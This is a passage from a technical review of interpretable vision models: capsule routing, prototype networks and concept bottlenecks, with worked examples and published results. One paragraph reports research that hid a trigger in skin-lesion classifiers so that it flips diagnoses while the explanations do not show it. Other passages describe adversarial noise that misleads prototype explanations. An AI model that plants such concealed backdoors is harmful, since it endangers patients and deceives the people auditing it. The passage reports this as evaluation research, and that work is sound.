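| 2 | 1.72 | 70% | 7% |
| 3 | 1.79 | 35% | 56% |
| 4 | 3.78 | 22% | 63% |
| 5 (digits) | | 30% | 0% |

The capsules in layer 2 have about seven living capsules above them. A capsule that used one parent on 90% of images and another on 10% would score 1.71, almost exactly the layer's average. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that routing in the middle layers is almost static. They attribute the greater variety in layer 4 to the class labels, which act directly on the capsules above it.

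A permanent parent would be correct for a part that occurs in only one kind of whole. But digits share most of their strokes, so in a real tree of parts, a stroke's parent should change more often than this.

A capsule that represents a part should be inactive when the part is absent, but all 16 first-layer capsules were active on every image. This result may not apply to the 2017 network, because its primary capsules each cover only a small area, whereas each first-layer capsule in Mitterreiter and colleagues' networks receives information from the whole image.

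They also tested whether rotating, shearing, rescaling or shifting an image affects the lengths of its capsules. In theory, these changes should alter only a capsule's direction, because the part is still there. They compared each capsule's lengths on many images before and after the change. In every layer they examined below the digits, the two sets of lengths became less alike as the changes got stronger.

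The same happened in the 2017 network's primary capsules, where it is less surprising. Sabour and colleagues intended low-level capsules to encode position partly by which of them are active, so moving a stroke should switch some off and others on. This explanation doesn't apply to capsules that receive the whole image.

Adding layers did not produce richer trees. In the best digit network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in the fourth capsule layer were dead. All the information used to tell the ten digits apart had to pass through the other three, and the network still classified 84% of transformed digits correctly. The three capsules' directions must have carried most of that information, since three capsules that are only on or off can distinguish at most eight cases. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy fell from 79% with two routing layers to 43% with six.

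### Why dead capsules stay dead

During training, the size of each adjustment depends on how much a small change would affect the loss. A vote is the product of a learned matrix W_ij and a capsule's output u_i, so each factor limits the adjustment to the other:

- The adjustment to W_ij is proportional to u_i.
- The push on u_i, which reaches it through the votes, is proportional to the matrices W_ij.

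A capsule's vote is its output multiplied by a learned weight, so the gradient each receives is proportional to the other. Suppose both are single numbers and the gradient at the vote is 1. If both equal 0.5, each receives a gradient of 0.5. If both equal 0.01, each receives 0.01, and if both are zero, neither receives any. Mitterreiter and colleagues observed that capsules whose length reached zero stayed there for the rest of training.

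Digit capsules avoid this because the margin loss acts directly on their lengths. If a digit capsule's length should be at least 0.9 but is only 0.01, the gradient of the loss with respect to that length has magnitude 2 × (0.9 − 0.01) = 1.78, so a small output does not make the gradient small.

Routing makes starvation more likely in the layers below. Each lower capsule's output is divided among the higher capsules, and a higher capsule with almost no length can't agree strongly with any vote, so its share goes to the others. In the example above, B's weights fell from 0.50 to 0.06 and 0.02. Mitterreiter and colleagues contrast this with transformer attention, where the weights add up to 1 for each receiver instead of each sender, so every receiver gets some input.

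### Taking routing out

If routing builds a useful tree, removing it should make the network worse. Mitterreiter and colleagues compared routing with equal, fixed weights, which assign every capsule to all its possible parents at once. Equal weights were more accurate in all 21 of the digit networks that did best with routing. In the top network, accuracy on transformed digits was 88% with routing and 92% with equal weights.

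They describe equal weights as better in general, but on CIFAR-10 routing did at least as well in all 21 networks they list. With equal weights, three of the deeper networks reached only 13% to 21% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. So routing can matter a great deal to training, even when the weights it produces hardly resemble a tree.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, had already argued that learned matrices can do the work of routing:

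s_j = Σ_i c_ij W_ij u_i = Σ_i W′_ij u_i, where W′_ij = c_ij W_ij

In the example, capsule 1 ends with a weight of 0.94 for A. A network without routing gets the same result if its matrix for that vote is 0.94 times as large, but only while the weight stays at 0.94. If the weight is 0.06 for another image, no single matrix can give both results. The argument therefore holds to the extent that routing is static, and Mitterreiter and colleagues later found static routing in the middle layers of their networks.

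Gu and Tresp also trained capsule networks without routing, by fixing all routing weights at the same value. Accuracy was slightly higher without routing on all four datasets, including SVHN (92.15% against 91.32%) and CIFAR-10 (76.28% against 74.64%). Changing single pose numbers still made the decoder redraw digits with different widths, rotations and stroke thicknesses, and the redrawings were more accurate than with routing. Because such redrawings appear without routing, they can't be evidence of a parse tree.

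### Transformed digits

The best-known result in favour of capsules was their lead over a convolutional network on transformed digits. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, showed that this lead depended on a weak baseline. The usual convolutional classifier averages each filter's values over all image positions before its final layer, but the one in the 2017 comparison did not. The table combines the results of Gu, Tresp and Hu with those of Gu and Tresp. Training stopped when each network reached about 99.2% accuracy on untransformed digits.

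| Network | Accuracy on transformed digits |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network from 2017 | 66% |
| Capsule network from 2017, with routing | 79% |
| The same without routing | 81.81% |
| Shared vote matrices, with routing | 89.03% |
| Shared vote matrices, without routing | 93.21% |
| Convolutional network with averaging | 94.11% |

In the 2017 network, each primary capsule uses its own matrices to compute its votes. Each matrix is trained only on strokes that appeared at its capsule's position, so a rotated digit can put an unfamiliar stroke there. Gu and Tresp instead used one matrix per digit, shared by all the primary capsules.

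This explains the improvement, but it also removes the structure that a tree would need. With a shared matrix and equal weights, the votes for digit j add up to a multiple of

Σ_i W_j u_i = W_j Σ_i u_i

The score depends only on the sum of all primary capsules, so rearranging their outputs across the image would leave every score unchanged. The last layer therefore can't detect whether the parts are in the right places. Gu, Tresp and Hu likewise attribute the gain to averaging over positions.

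Other capsule designs also do well without routing. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* reached 99.83% accuracy on MNIST with a single network in which each entry of a lower capsule feeds only the matching entry of a higher one. The network relied on heavily varied training images, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of removing routing.

### Two digits in one picture

Overlapping digits are a better test of routing, because capsules in the same picture need different parents. Sabour and colleagues laid one digit over another and counted an answer as correct only if the network named both. Increasing routing from one round to three reduced the error from 7.5% to 5.2%.

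Later results conflict on whether routing improves accuracy. Gu and Tresp measured 95% accuracy with routing and 95.49% without. Gu, Tresp and Hu, who trained on 6 million of these pictures, measured 93.26% with routing and 90.07% without. Sharing the matrices, which had helped a lot with single digits, reduced accuracy to 86.44%.

Gu, Tresp and Hu think that routing and separate matrices help here because they let the network represent more complicated functions. In their experiments, a convolutional network with large kernels and no averaging did even better, with 97.11% accuracy compared with 95.18% for the capsule network. Their explanation is plausible, but accuracy alone can't rule out that the capsule network builds a tree. Because the researchers know which pixels came from which digit, they could test directly whether the strokes of each digit send their largest weights to that digit's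 capsule.

### Which components make capsules readable

To find which feature of a capsule network makes the pose drawings readable, Gu, Tresp and Hu started with a convolutional network whose decoder receives 160 internal values, and added the capsule network's features one at a time. They first split the values into ten groups and gave the decoder only the group for the correct digit. Then they added squashing, which makes the network equivalent to a capsule network without routing. Finally, they added routing.

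To measure readability, they transformed a digit in one way, such as rotating it by different amounts, and recorded how much each of the capsule's 16 numbers varied. They divided these variances by their total and scored how far the result was from an even spread. The score is 0 if all the numbers vary equally and 2.77, the natural logarithm of 16, if only one varies.

| Network | Rotation | Sideways shift | Scale |
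|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder receives all values | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| Decoder receives only the correct digit's values | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0052 |
| With squashing as well | 0.0325 | 0.2010 | 0.0146 |
| With routing as well | 0.0031 | 0.0107 | 0.0026 |

Restricting the decoder and adding squashing both raised the scores, while routing cut them by a factor of five to 24 across the six transformations tested. Even the highest score, 0.3192 for vertical shifts without routing, is far below 2.77. Most properties are therefore still spread over many numbers, which fits the mixed drawings the Antwerp researchers saw.

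### Replies in favour of routing

One reply is that the idea is good but dynamic routing implements it poorly. *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning* (2020) argues that a tree requires one strong routing weight per lower capsule, and that dynamic routing leaves the weights too evenly spread. The paper measures this spread as entropy. With two possible parents, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1 bit, while weights of 0.98 and 0.02 have 0.14 bits.

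Penalizing high routing entropy during training made capsule networks better at detecting changes in how an object's parts fit together, with similar accuracy on ordinary classification. Convolutional networks did not detect these changes. This is some of the best evidence that routing can help a network respond to the arrangement of parts. A tree needs more than low entropy, though, because a capsule that sends everything to the same parent on every image also has zero entropy.

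Researchers also disagree about whether high entropy is the usual problem. Gu and Tresp report that routing weights drift towards 0 or 1 as training continues, and blame this for poorer results on transformed digits.

*Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything* (2022) rounds the routing weights to a few levels, treats each resulting list of weights as a tree, and counts how often each tree occurs among images of the same class. Fewer distinct trees give a lower entropy, which the paper takes as a sign of stronger connections. A network that recognised every 7 from the same strokes would have low entropy, but so would one whose weights were the same for every image. Reporting this entropy together with Mitterreiter and colleagues' diversity measure would distinguish the two.

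Another reply is that these results concern particular implementations. Mitterreiter and colleagues studied only the original kind of routing and say that an exhaustive test is difficult because capsules have no formal definition. They expect similar problems wherever higher capsules compete for votes in the same way. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues count generative and geometric models as capsule designs, some of which learn without class labels. Such a model might find parts that don't need to be separated for classification.

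Some later designs handle transformed digits well. Gu, Tresp and Hu list accuracies of 93.1% for matrix capsules and 92.21% for the stacked capsule autoencoder, which learns parts by redrawing images. But a convolutional network with averaging reached 94.11% without any tree, so these accuracies aren't evidence that the later models have one. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite an earlier finding that capsules fail to specialise without supervision, so training without labels is not enough to produce a tree.

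### Tests from 2025 and 2026

SynDaCaTE, a synthetic dataset from Levi and van der Wilk, lets researchers test separately how well a model finds the parts in an image and how well it works out the wholes from those parts. Its objects are lines, characters made of lines, and words made of characters, and the program that draws them records the position and form of each one.

Levi and van der Wilk trained the 2017 capsule network and a small modern convolutional network to classify single objects from images. With few training examples, the capsule network did much worse. They then replaced the images with the internal values of another network they had trained to locate the parts. Both classifiers now needed far fewer examples and performed almost equally well.

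The capsule network was therefore weakest at finding parts. Its routing also gave it no clear advantage in the second step, which routing was designed for. On a related task, predicting whole characters from a shuffled list of their lines, a transformer with at least two attention layers had less than a tenth of the error of the other models tested. These experiments measure how efficiently networks learn, so they don't show whether the capsule network's routing weights matched the known parts.

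Some researchers now want to build hierarchies without routing. Hinton's 2021 proposal GLOM gives every image location a separate vector for each level, such as "nostril", "nose" and "face". Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, argue that routing becomes noisier with each layer and that the higher capsules tend to become identical. They suggest representing a part's relation to its whole by a fixed angle between two vectors. Their paper is conceptual and leaves the measurements to a later one.

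The newest test, from November 2026, uses slots instead of capsules. Slots are vectors that compete for patches of an image, so each comes to represent one region. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) built two models, each with a level of object slots and a level of part slots. One finds objects first, then parts within each object's region. The other finds parts first and groups them into objects.

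They compared the results with objects and parts that people had marked in photographs. A part counted as found if a slot's region and the marked region overlapped by at least half of their combined area. The objects-first model found 2.21% of the parts and the parts-first model found 1.74%. They could check whether a part was assigned to the right object only if that object had also been matched, which left 0.73% and 0.60% of all marked parts. Of those, the models assigned 96% and 98% to the right object.

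The high percentages are less impressive than they look. The objects-first model searches for parts only inside an object's region, so a part it finds there almost automatically gets the right parent. The parts it found may also have been the easiest.

The slots were still useful for other tasks. A language model answered 48.4% of questions about images correctly when given both levels of slots from the objects-first model, 48.1% when given the same number of slots without a hierarchy, and 48.6% when given the part slots alone.

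Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained the slots only to reproduce the internal values of an existing vision model, and they point out that this training doesn't favour any particular division into parts. A chair could be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, or a collection of surfaces and edges. Capsule networks trained on class labels have the same problem, because the label "chair" doesn't specify the parts either.

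## Prototype networks and the image patches shown for them

Unlike capsule networks trained on class labels, prototype networks have a picture for each part they learn, though they also train on class labels alone. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built the best-known one, ProtoPNet, and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. Rudin, who made the general case for readable models, is a co-author. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by matching patches of the new photograph with patches of training photographs and giving each pair a similarity score.

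### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph, 224 pixels square, into a seven-by-seven grid of cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Prototypes have the same length, and each species has ten of them, which makes 2,000 in all. Scoring then takes four steps:

1. Measure the squared distance d² between each prototype and each cell's feature vector, by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up.
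2. Convert each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)). The tiny constant ε keeps the similarity finite when d² is 0.
3. For each prototype, keep only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. For each species, multiply these highest similarities by learned weights and add up the results.

At the start of training, a species gives a weight of 1 to its own prototypes and −0.5 to all the others.

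Suppose a picture has three cells, with feature vectors (0.9, 0.2), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), and ε is 0.0001. The network has two prototypes for a woodpecker and one for a sparrow.

| Prototype | d² to cell 1 | d² to cell 2 | d² to cell 3 | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 4.61 |
| Woodpecker wing (0.3, 0.6) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 3.26 |
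| Sparrow head (0.7, 0.9) | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.93 |

The woodpecker's score is 4.61 + 3.26 − 0.5 × 1.93 = 6.9. The sparrow's is 1.93 − 0.5 × (4.61 + 3.26) = −2.0, so the network classifies the image as a woodpecker.

Training first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. The loss penalises wrong answers, photographs with no cell close to a prototype of their own species, and photographs with a cell close to a prototype of another species. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from the training photographs of its species. Each prototype is now identical to the feature vector of one cell in a known photograph, which people can look at. Finally, training adjusts only the weights in step 4 and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that predictions depend mainly on what a bird resembles.

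Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it won't change a correct prediction if the moves are small and the winning species leads by enough. With ten prototypes per species, their bound requires a lead of more than 13.8, so it covers only confident predictions. In practice, the finished network was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same convolutional network without prototypes, and it was more accurate for two of the six networks they tried.

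Chen and colleagues draw a prototype by enlarging its seven-by-seven map of similarities to the size of the training photograph and showing the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. They mark the matching patch in a new photograph in a similar way. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype had a similarity of 6.499 and a rectangle around the bird's head, and another had a similarity of 4.392 and a rectangle around its wing.

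### The exact part of the explanation

Chen and colleagues write that their explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". This is correct for the similarities. In the example, setting the wing similarity to 0 lowers the woodpecker's score by exactly 3.26 and raises the sparrow's by 1.63, as anyone can predict from the weights. The similarities therefore satisfy nativeness and agreement, two of the conditions that Madsen and colleagues set for interpretable models, while a capsule's pose drawings satisfy neither.

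The network doesn't use the rectangles to compute anything. To read "the head looks like that head" from a pair of them, a person has to assume that nearby feature vectors come from patches that look alike, and that a cell's feature vector depends only on the pixels inside the rectangle. The network's design guarantees neither assumption.

Later designs changed how the network uses prototypes more than how people read them. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes several: ProtoPShare lets species share prototypes, Deformable ProtoPNet lets the parts of a prototype shift relative to each other, and ProtoTree arranges the comparisons in a decision tree. PIP-Net treats each of the convolutional network's output channels as a prototype, rather than using separate prototype vectors, and trains the channels to respond alike to two altered versions of the same patch.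 *OPAL* (2026) replaces ProtoPNet's several training stages with one.

### Similar features from patches that look different

Researchers can test the first assumption by looking for patches that match in feature space but look different. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) did this with an earlier network whose prototypes were whole handwritten digits. After deliberate changes to its pixels, an image of a 2 could be closest to the prototype of a 0 while the network still labelled it a 2.

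In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet by taking a correctly classified photograph of a bird and searching for faint noise that would move a prototype's best match to another part of the photograph. The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one example, a prototype taken from another bird's head matched this bird's head before they added the noise and its stomach afterwards, with a higher similarity score. The network still named the right species.

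For each of 200 photographs, they tried this with the five most similar prototypes and counted a success if they could move at least one. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a network built on ResNet-18 and 93.0% with one built on ResNet-34. Training on noisy photographs cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered the networks' accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, respectively.

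Most image classifiers are vulnerable to noise designed to fool them, so this test is weak evidence about how prototype networks handle ordinary photographs. Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is closer to what could happen by accident, for example if half a collection came from a different source. They saved the photographs of 100 species, chosen at random from the 200, as heavily compressed JPEG files, a change people can hardly see. A ResNet-18 version trained on this collection reached 80.19% accuracy on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 44.75% on the originals.

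The photographs of the other 100 species make up half of the test set and are identical in both tests, so the network's predictions for them can't have changed. The whole loss therefore comes from the compressed species, whose accuracy must have fallen by about 71 points. The network had learned to recognise these species partly by their compression marks, while the patches it displayed still looked like matching parts of birds. Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, mostly fixed this. Accuracy was then 76.32% on the originals and 74.70% on the compressed set, and the similarities still varied between the two versions of a photograph, but less than before.

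*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes adding a description of what each prototype responds to. The method changes an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and measures how much the image's similarity to the prototype changes. This could reveal that a prototype responds to colour when people see a shape, but it only tests properties chosen in advance, and these five don't include compression artefacts.

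Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, took the opposite approach, changing the pictures while trying to keep the predictions. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, trained on the same 200 bird species. They replaced each prototype with the most similar patch features from photographs of cars, then fine-tuned the network. Accuracy at identifying birds fell from 87.2% to 85.7% in the best of their three networks and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. In one explanation for a correctly identified least auklet, a small seabird, the bird's eye was matched to a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

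Baniecki and Biecek also did this with photographs of bird species that the network doesn't classify, and the best network kept 85.6% accuracy. These pictures would look plausible to a viewer, whereas headlights in an explanation for a bird would show that something is wrong. The result means that high accuracy is no evidence that the displayed patches show what the network recognises. It doesn't mean that headlights and eyes have identical features, because fine-tuning the last layer helped the altered networks recover.

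They also hid a trigger in PIP-Net models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. A small pattern in a corner of the image was meant to reverse the diagnosis, while extra training kept the marked image's features close to those of the unmarked version so that the explanation would not point to the corner. In one model, the trigger changed 91.0% of diagnoses, while accuracy on unmarked images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. An attacker would need access to the training process, but someone who checked the model by looking at its highlighted patches could miss the trigger.

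### What lies outside the rectangle

The second assumption, that a cell's features come from the pixels in the rectangle, conflicts with how convolutional networks work. Dividing the photograph evenly gives each cell in the seven-by-seven grid a square of 32 by 32 pixels. But after just two three-by-three layers, each output depends on a five-by-five area, and a deep network has dozens of layers, some of which widen that area further by shrinking the grid. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that a single similarity score can depend on the entire photograph. ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the area that affects each cell but never uses it to draw the patches.

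Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much pixels outside the rectangle can affect the similarity. For each test photograph, they found the most similar prototype, drew its rectangle, and searched for noise outside the rectangle that would lower the similarity as much as possible. If the similarity depended only on the pixels inside, the noise would have no effect. In ProtoPNet, it lowered the similarity by 23.7% on average. It also moved the rectangle. On average, the old and new rectangles overlapped in only 76% of the total area they covered.

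To fix this, they cover random areas of the photographs during training and penalise the network if a prototype's similarities change when everything outside its rectangle is blank. The table shows the best version of each network. "Fall" is the average drop in similarity, and the accuracies are from before and after the noise.

| Network | Fall, original | Accuracy, original | Fall, repaired | Accuracy, repaired |
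|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4%, then 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5%, then 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8%, then 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, then 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5%, then 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9%, then 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6%, then 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6%, then 81.5% |

The repair worked well for three of the four networks and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. It did little for ProtoPool, in which species share prototypes. TesNet was the most robust even without the repair, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to its comparing vectors by projecting one onto the other instead of measuring the distance between them. The similarities are better evidence than the accuracies, because noise outside one prototype's rectangle can fall inside another's, where it should affect that prototype's similarity. The penalty also trains networks for almost exactly what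 the test measures, so a network could pass this test and still fail a different test.

Another remedy is to keep the network unchanged and draw better patches. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the usual enlarged map with two methods that trace a similarity back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrads estimates how strongly each pixel affects the similarity, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) divides the similarity among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the pixels.

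They tested each method by deleting the pixels it ranked highest, in small steps up to 2% of the photograph, and measuring how much of the similarity remained. If a method finds the right pixels, little should remain after they are deleted. The table gives the average over all the steps for patches in test photographs.

| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
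| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |

For ProtoTree on birds, the pixels that the usual method marks as most important hardly affect the similarity score. The methods differ least on cropped birds, probably because the bird fills so much of the picture that even an inaccurate method marks pixels on it. PRP was the best of the three methods in all four cases, but much of the similarity remained even after the pixels it marked were deleted. Xu-Darme and colleagues had to delete about 7% of the photograph before the similarity of a typical ProtoTree prototype fell below a fifth of its original value, so those prototypes respond to larger areas than a small patch suggests.

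Badly drawn patches can also make a network look worse than it is. With the enlarged map, 35.4% of ProtoTree's bird prototypes seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the marked pixels were on the bird. With PRP, only one prototype (0.5%) did, and with SmoothGrads, 8.7% did, so even the better methods give different estimates of how many prototypes depend on the background. People who rely on the default pictures might reject a sound network as biased, or miss a real bias like the one in the JPEG experiment.

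### How many prototypes a person would have to read

People usually see only the few most similar prototypes for a photograph. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, counted how many prototypes are active, meaning their similarity is more than a tenth of the highest. They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets and compared them on 22 measures. On birds, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active per photograph, compared with 168 of 205 for ProtoPool and 68 of 858 for PIP-Net.

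ProtoPNet's figure looks worse than it is. Its similarity score falls slowly with distance, so in the woodpecker example a prototype would count as active up to a squared distance of 1.7, even though the best match is at 0.01. Most active prototypes also have little effect on any given species' score. Schlinge and colleagues found that 99.3% of the weights in the last layer were close to zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes for each species. A person could examine 14 patches, but comparing all 200 species would mean examining far more.

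People can't tell from one patch what a prototype will match in other images. Schlinge and colleagues checked which labelled parts of a bird, such as beak or wing, fell inside each prototype's patch across the test photographs. In all three networks, prototypes tended to cover several parts rather than just one. PIP-Net was slightly more consistent than the others and the most accurate, at 74.0% on birds compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet.

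Chen and colleagues had suggested deleting prototypes whose nearest training patches come from many species, because such prototypes usually show background. Schlinge and colleagues tried this, which removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the remaining patches overlapped the background about as much as before. They also tested PRP by adding noise outside the patches it draws. The results were mixed, and the patches best matched what the network used in PIP-Net, so a better drawing method works best when the network already separates its features well.

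These networks may not show the designs at their best. Schlinge and colleagues report accuracies on birds and cars that are mostly five to ten percentage points below those in the original reports. They also gave PIP-Net a 7-by-7 grid, while its designers used a 28-by-28 one.

### Processing each part separately

Vision transformers make the location problem worse, because each patch's token can take in information from every other patch. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026), Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams measured this effect in transformer classifiers that explain their decisions through image regions. They processed each region with all the other patches removed. On the 200 bird species, accuracy fell by 33 points for the two least affected classifiers, by 40 for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, and by 82 for ProtoViT, which brought ProtoViT almost to chance.

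Part of this loss could arise because these networks had never processed a region alone. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers on isolated regions, which recovered only some of the accuracy. They also painted over a region with the image's average colour and measured how much evidence the classifier still assigned to it. Existing classifiers kept 75% to 95% of the evidence.

Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, prevents this by design. It divides the object into six parts and passes each one through the transformer separately. Some evidence depends on how two parts go together, so the classifier also processes each of the 15 pairs. The score for a species is the sum of 21 terms, one for each part and one for each pair. Painting over a part left only 3% of its evidence. The terms also predicted how much removing a part would change the output, with a rank correlation of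 0.94, while no competing method exceeded 0.34.

Across 11 datasets, IsoPartFormer was more accurate on average than the existing explainable classifiers. Its main version uses a very large transformer, which may account for some of the advantage. The parts aren't quite isolated from the rest of the image, because the classifier uses the whole image to decide where each part begins and ends, and weights each part by its share of the object's area.

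IsoPartFormer mostly solves the problem of where the evidence comes from, but it still compares feature vectors, so it doesn't guarantee that similar features look similar to people. In a collection like Hoffmann and colleagues' JPEG photographs, the compression marks would be inside every part. A classifier that processed a bird's head in isolation could still recognise the species from those marks, even though the explanation would show a head.

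## Concept bottlenecks and what passes through a named unit

A prototype network shows people a patch and leaves them to work out what it stands for. In a concept bottleneck, people first choose a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and label the training photographs with them. The network learns to turn a photograph into one value per concept, and a second, usually simple, predictor identifies the species from those values alone.

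Researchers had built such networks for particular tasks before *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a general method. The method is to take an ordinary image classifier, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a training penalty for differences between each unit's value and the human label.

### Correcting a concept value

Suppose a network has three concept values between 0 and 1, for red wing (r), curved beak (k) and striped breast (s), and chooses between two species:

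- finch = 2r − k + s
- thrasher = −r + 2k + s

| | Red wing | Curved beak | Striped breast | Finch | Thrasher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's values | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| After the correction | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The network classifies a bird as a thrasher. If a person sees that the beak is straight and sets the value for "curved beak" to 0, the classification changes to finch. The weights are enough to calculate this effect exactly.

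Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. On knee x-rays, where the network grades arthritis from ten concepts such as bone spurs, correcting two concepts cut the average error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. They also used 112 yes-or-no concepts on CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species on which Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet. Corrections helped there too, though it took several to make a large difference. Without corrections, their best concept bottleneck named the species correctly 80.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network.

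Concepts also made the networks less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the best concept bottlenecks. Many species share each concept, so the networks saw each concept against more than one kind of background during training.

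"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways to train the concept stage and the predictor that follows it. In independent training, the predictor learns from the human concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the values that the finished concept stage produces. In joint training, both stages learn together, so errors in predicting the species also change the concept values. Joint training gave the highest accuracy of the three on birds, but correcting the concept values worked best after independent training. In one joint network for x-rays, which gave the concept labels little weight, replacing the concept values with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse.

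### How a value can carry more than its name

Suppose two species both have red wings, but the "red wing" value r is 0.62 on photographs of one and 0.58 on photographs of the other. A person would read both values as "probably red", but the predictor can tell the species apart by computing 50 × (r − 0.60), which gives 1 for the first and −1 for the second. This is leakage, meaning that a concept value carries information about the answer beyond what its name describes.

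Now a person looks at a bird of the second species, sees that its wing is red, and corrects the value to 1. With this accurate correction, the formula gives 50 × 0.4 = 20, and the network confidently but wrongly predicts the first species.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example with two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, but a network could make the value for "fur" slightly higher than the value for "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. The predictor then only has to compare the two values to tell cats from dogs.

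Two papers from 2021 found that a concept unit can carry more than its named concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained networks to grade knee x-rays through a single concept. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the true value had an average error of 0.80, while a jointly trained network had an error of 0.44. The network's concept unit must therefore have carried other information about the grade. Independent and sequential training gave errors of 0.79 and 0.75, so joint training seemed to be the cause.

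Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage without joint training. Their network had two concept values, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which a predictor used to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false, and a predictor given only those true labels could only guess. With the network's values, the predictor was right 69% of the time. Those values vary with how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, which differs between, say, a 9 and a 0.

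Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the label depended on three independent properties, but the network had concept labels for only two. Given the true values of those two, a predictor ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained network did so 99.9% of the time, because its two concept values also contained information about the third property.

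One remedy is to round each value to yes or no before the predictor receives it. Both 0.62 and 0.58 become 1, so the difference between them is lost. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image surprisingly well, so a list of 112 rounded values can still carry a great deal of information.

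### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

In October 2026, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues tested how well bird concepts alone can identify species (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*). They trained classifiers to name the species using only the concept labels that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept networks have reported accuracies over 70%.

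The labels account for part of this gap. Only one crowd worker labelled each photograph, and workers sometimes recorded features of parts that the photograph doesn't show. Yes-or-no labels also discard differences in colour and shape that a network could legitimately use. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range, not as an upper limit.

Koh and colleagues reduced the noise in the labels by majority vote. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wing", every crow photograph got it. This gives all photographs of a species the same 112 labels, even for parts that are not visible. The voted labels agree with the original ones in 82% of cases, so about 20 of the 112 differ on an average photograph. In nearly two-thirds of these conflicts, the annotator saw a feature that the vote had marked as absent, which can happen when males and females have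 different plumage.

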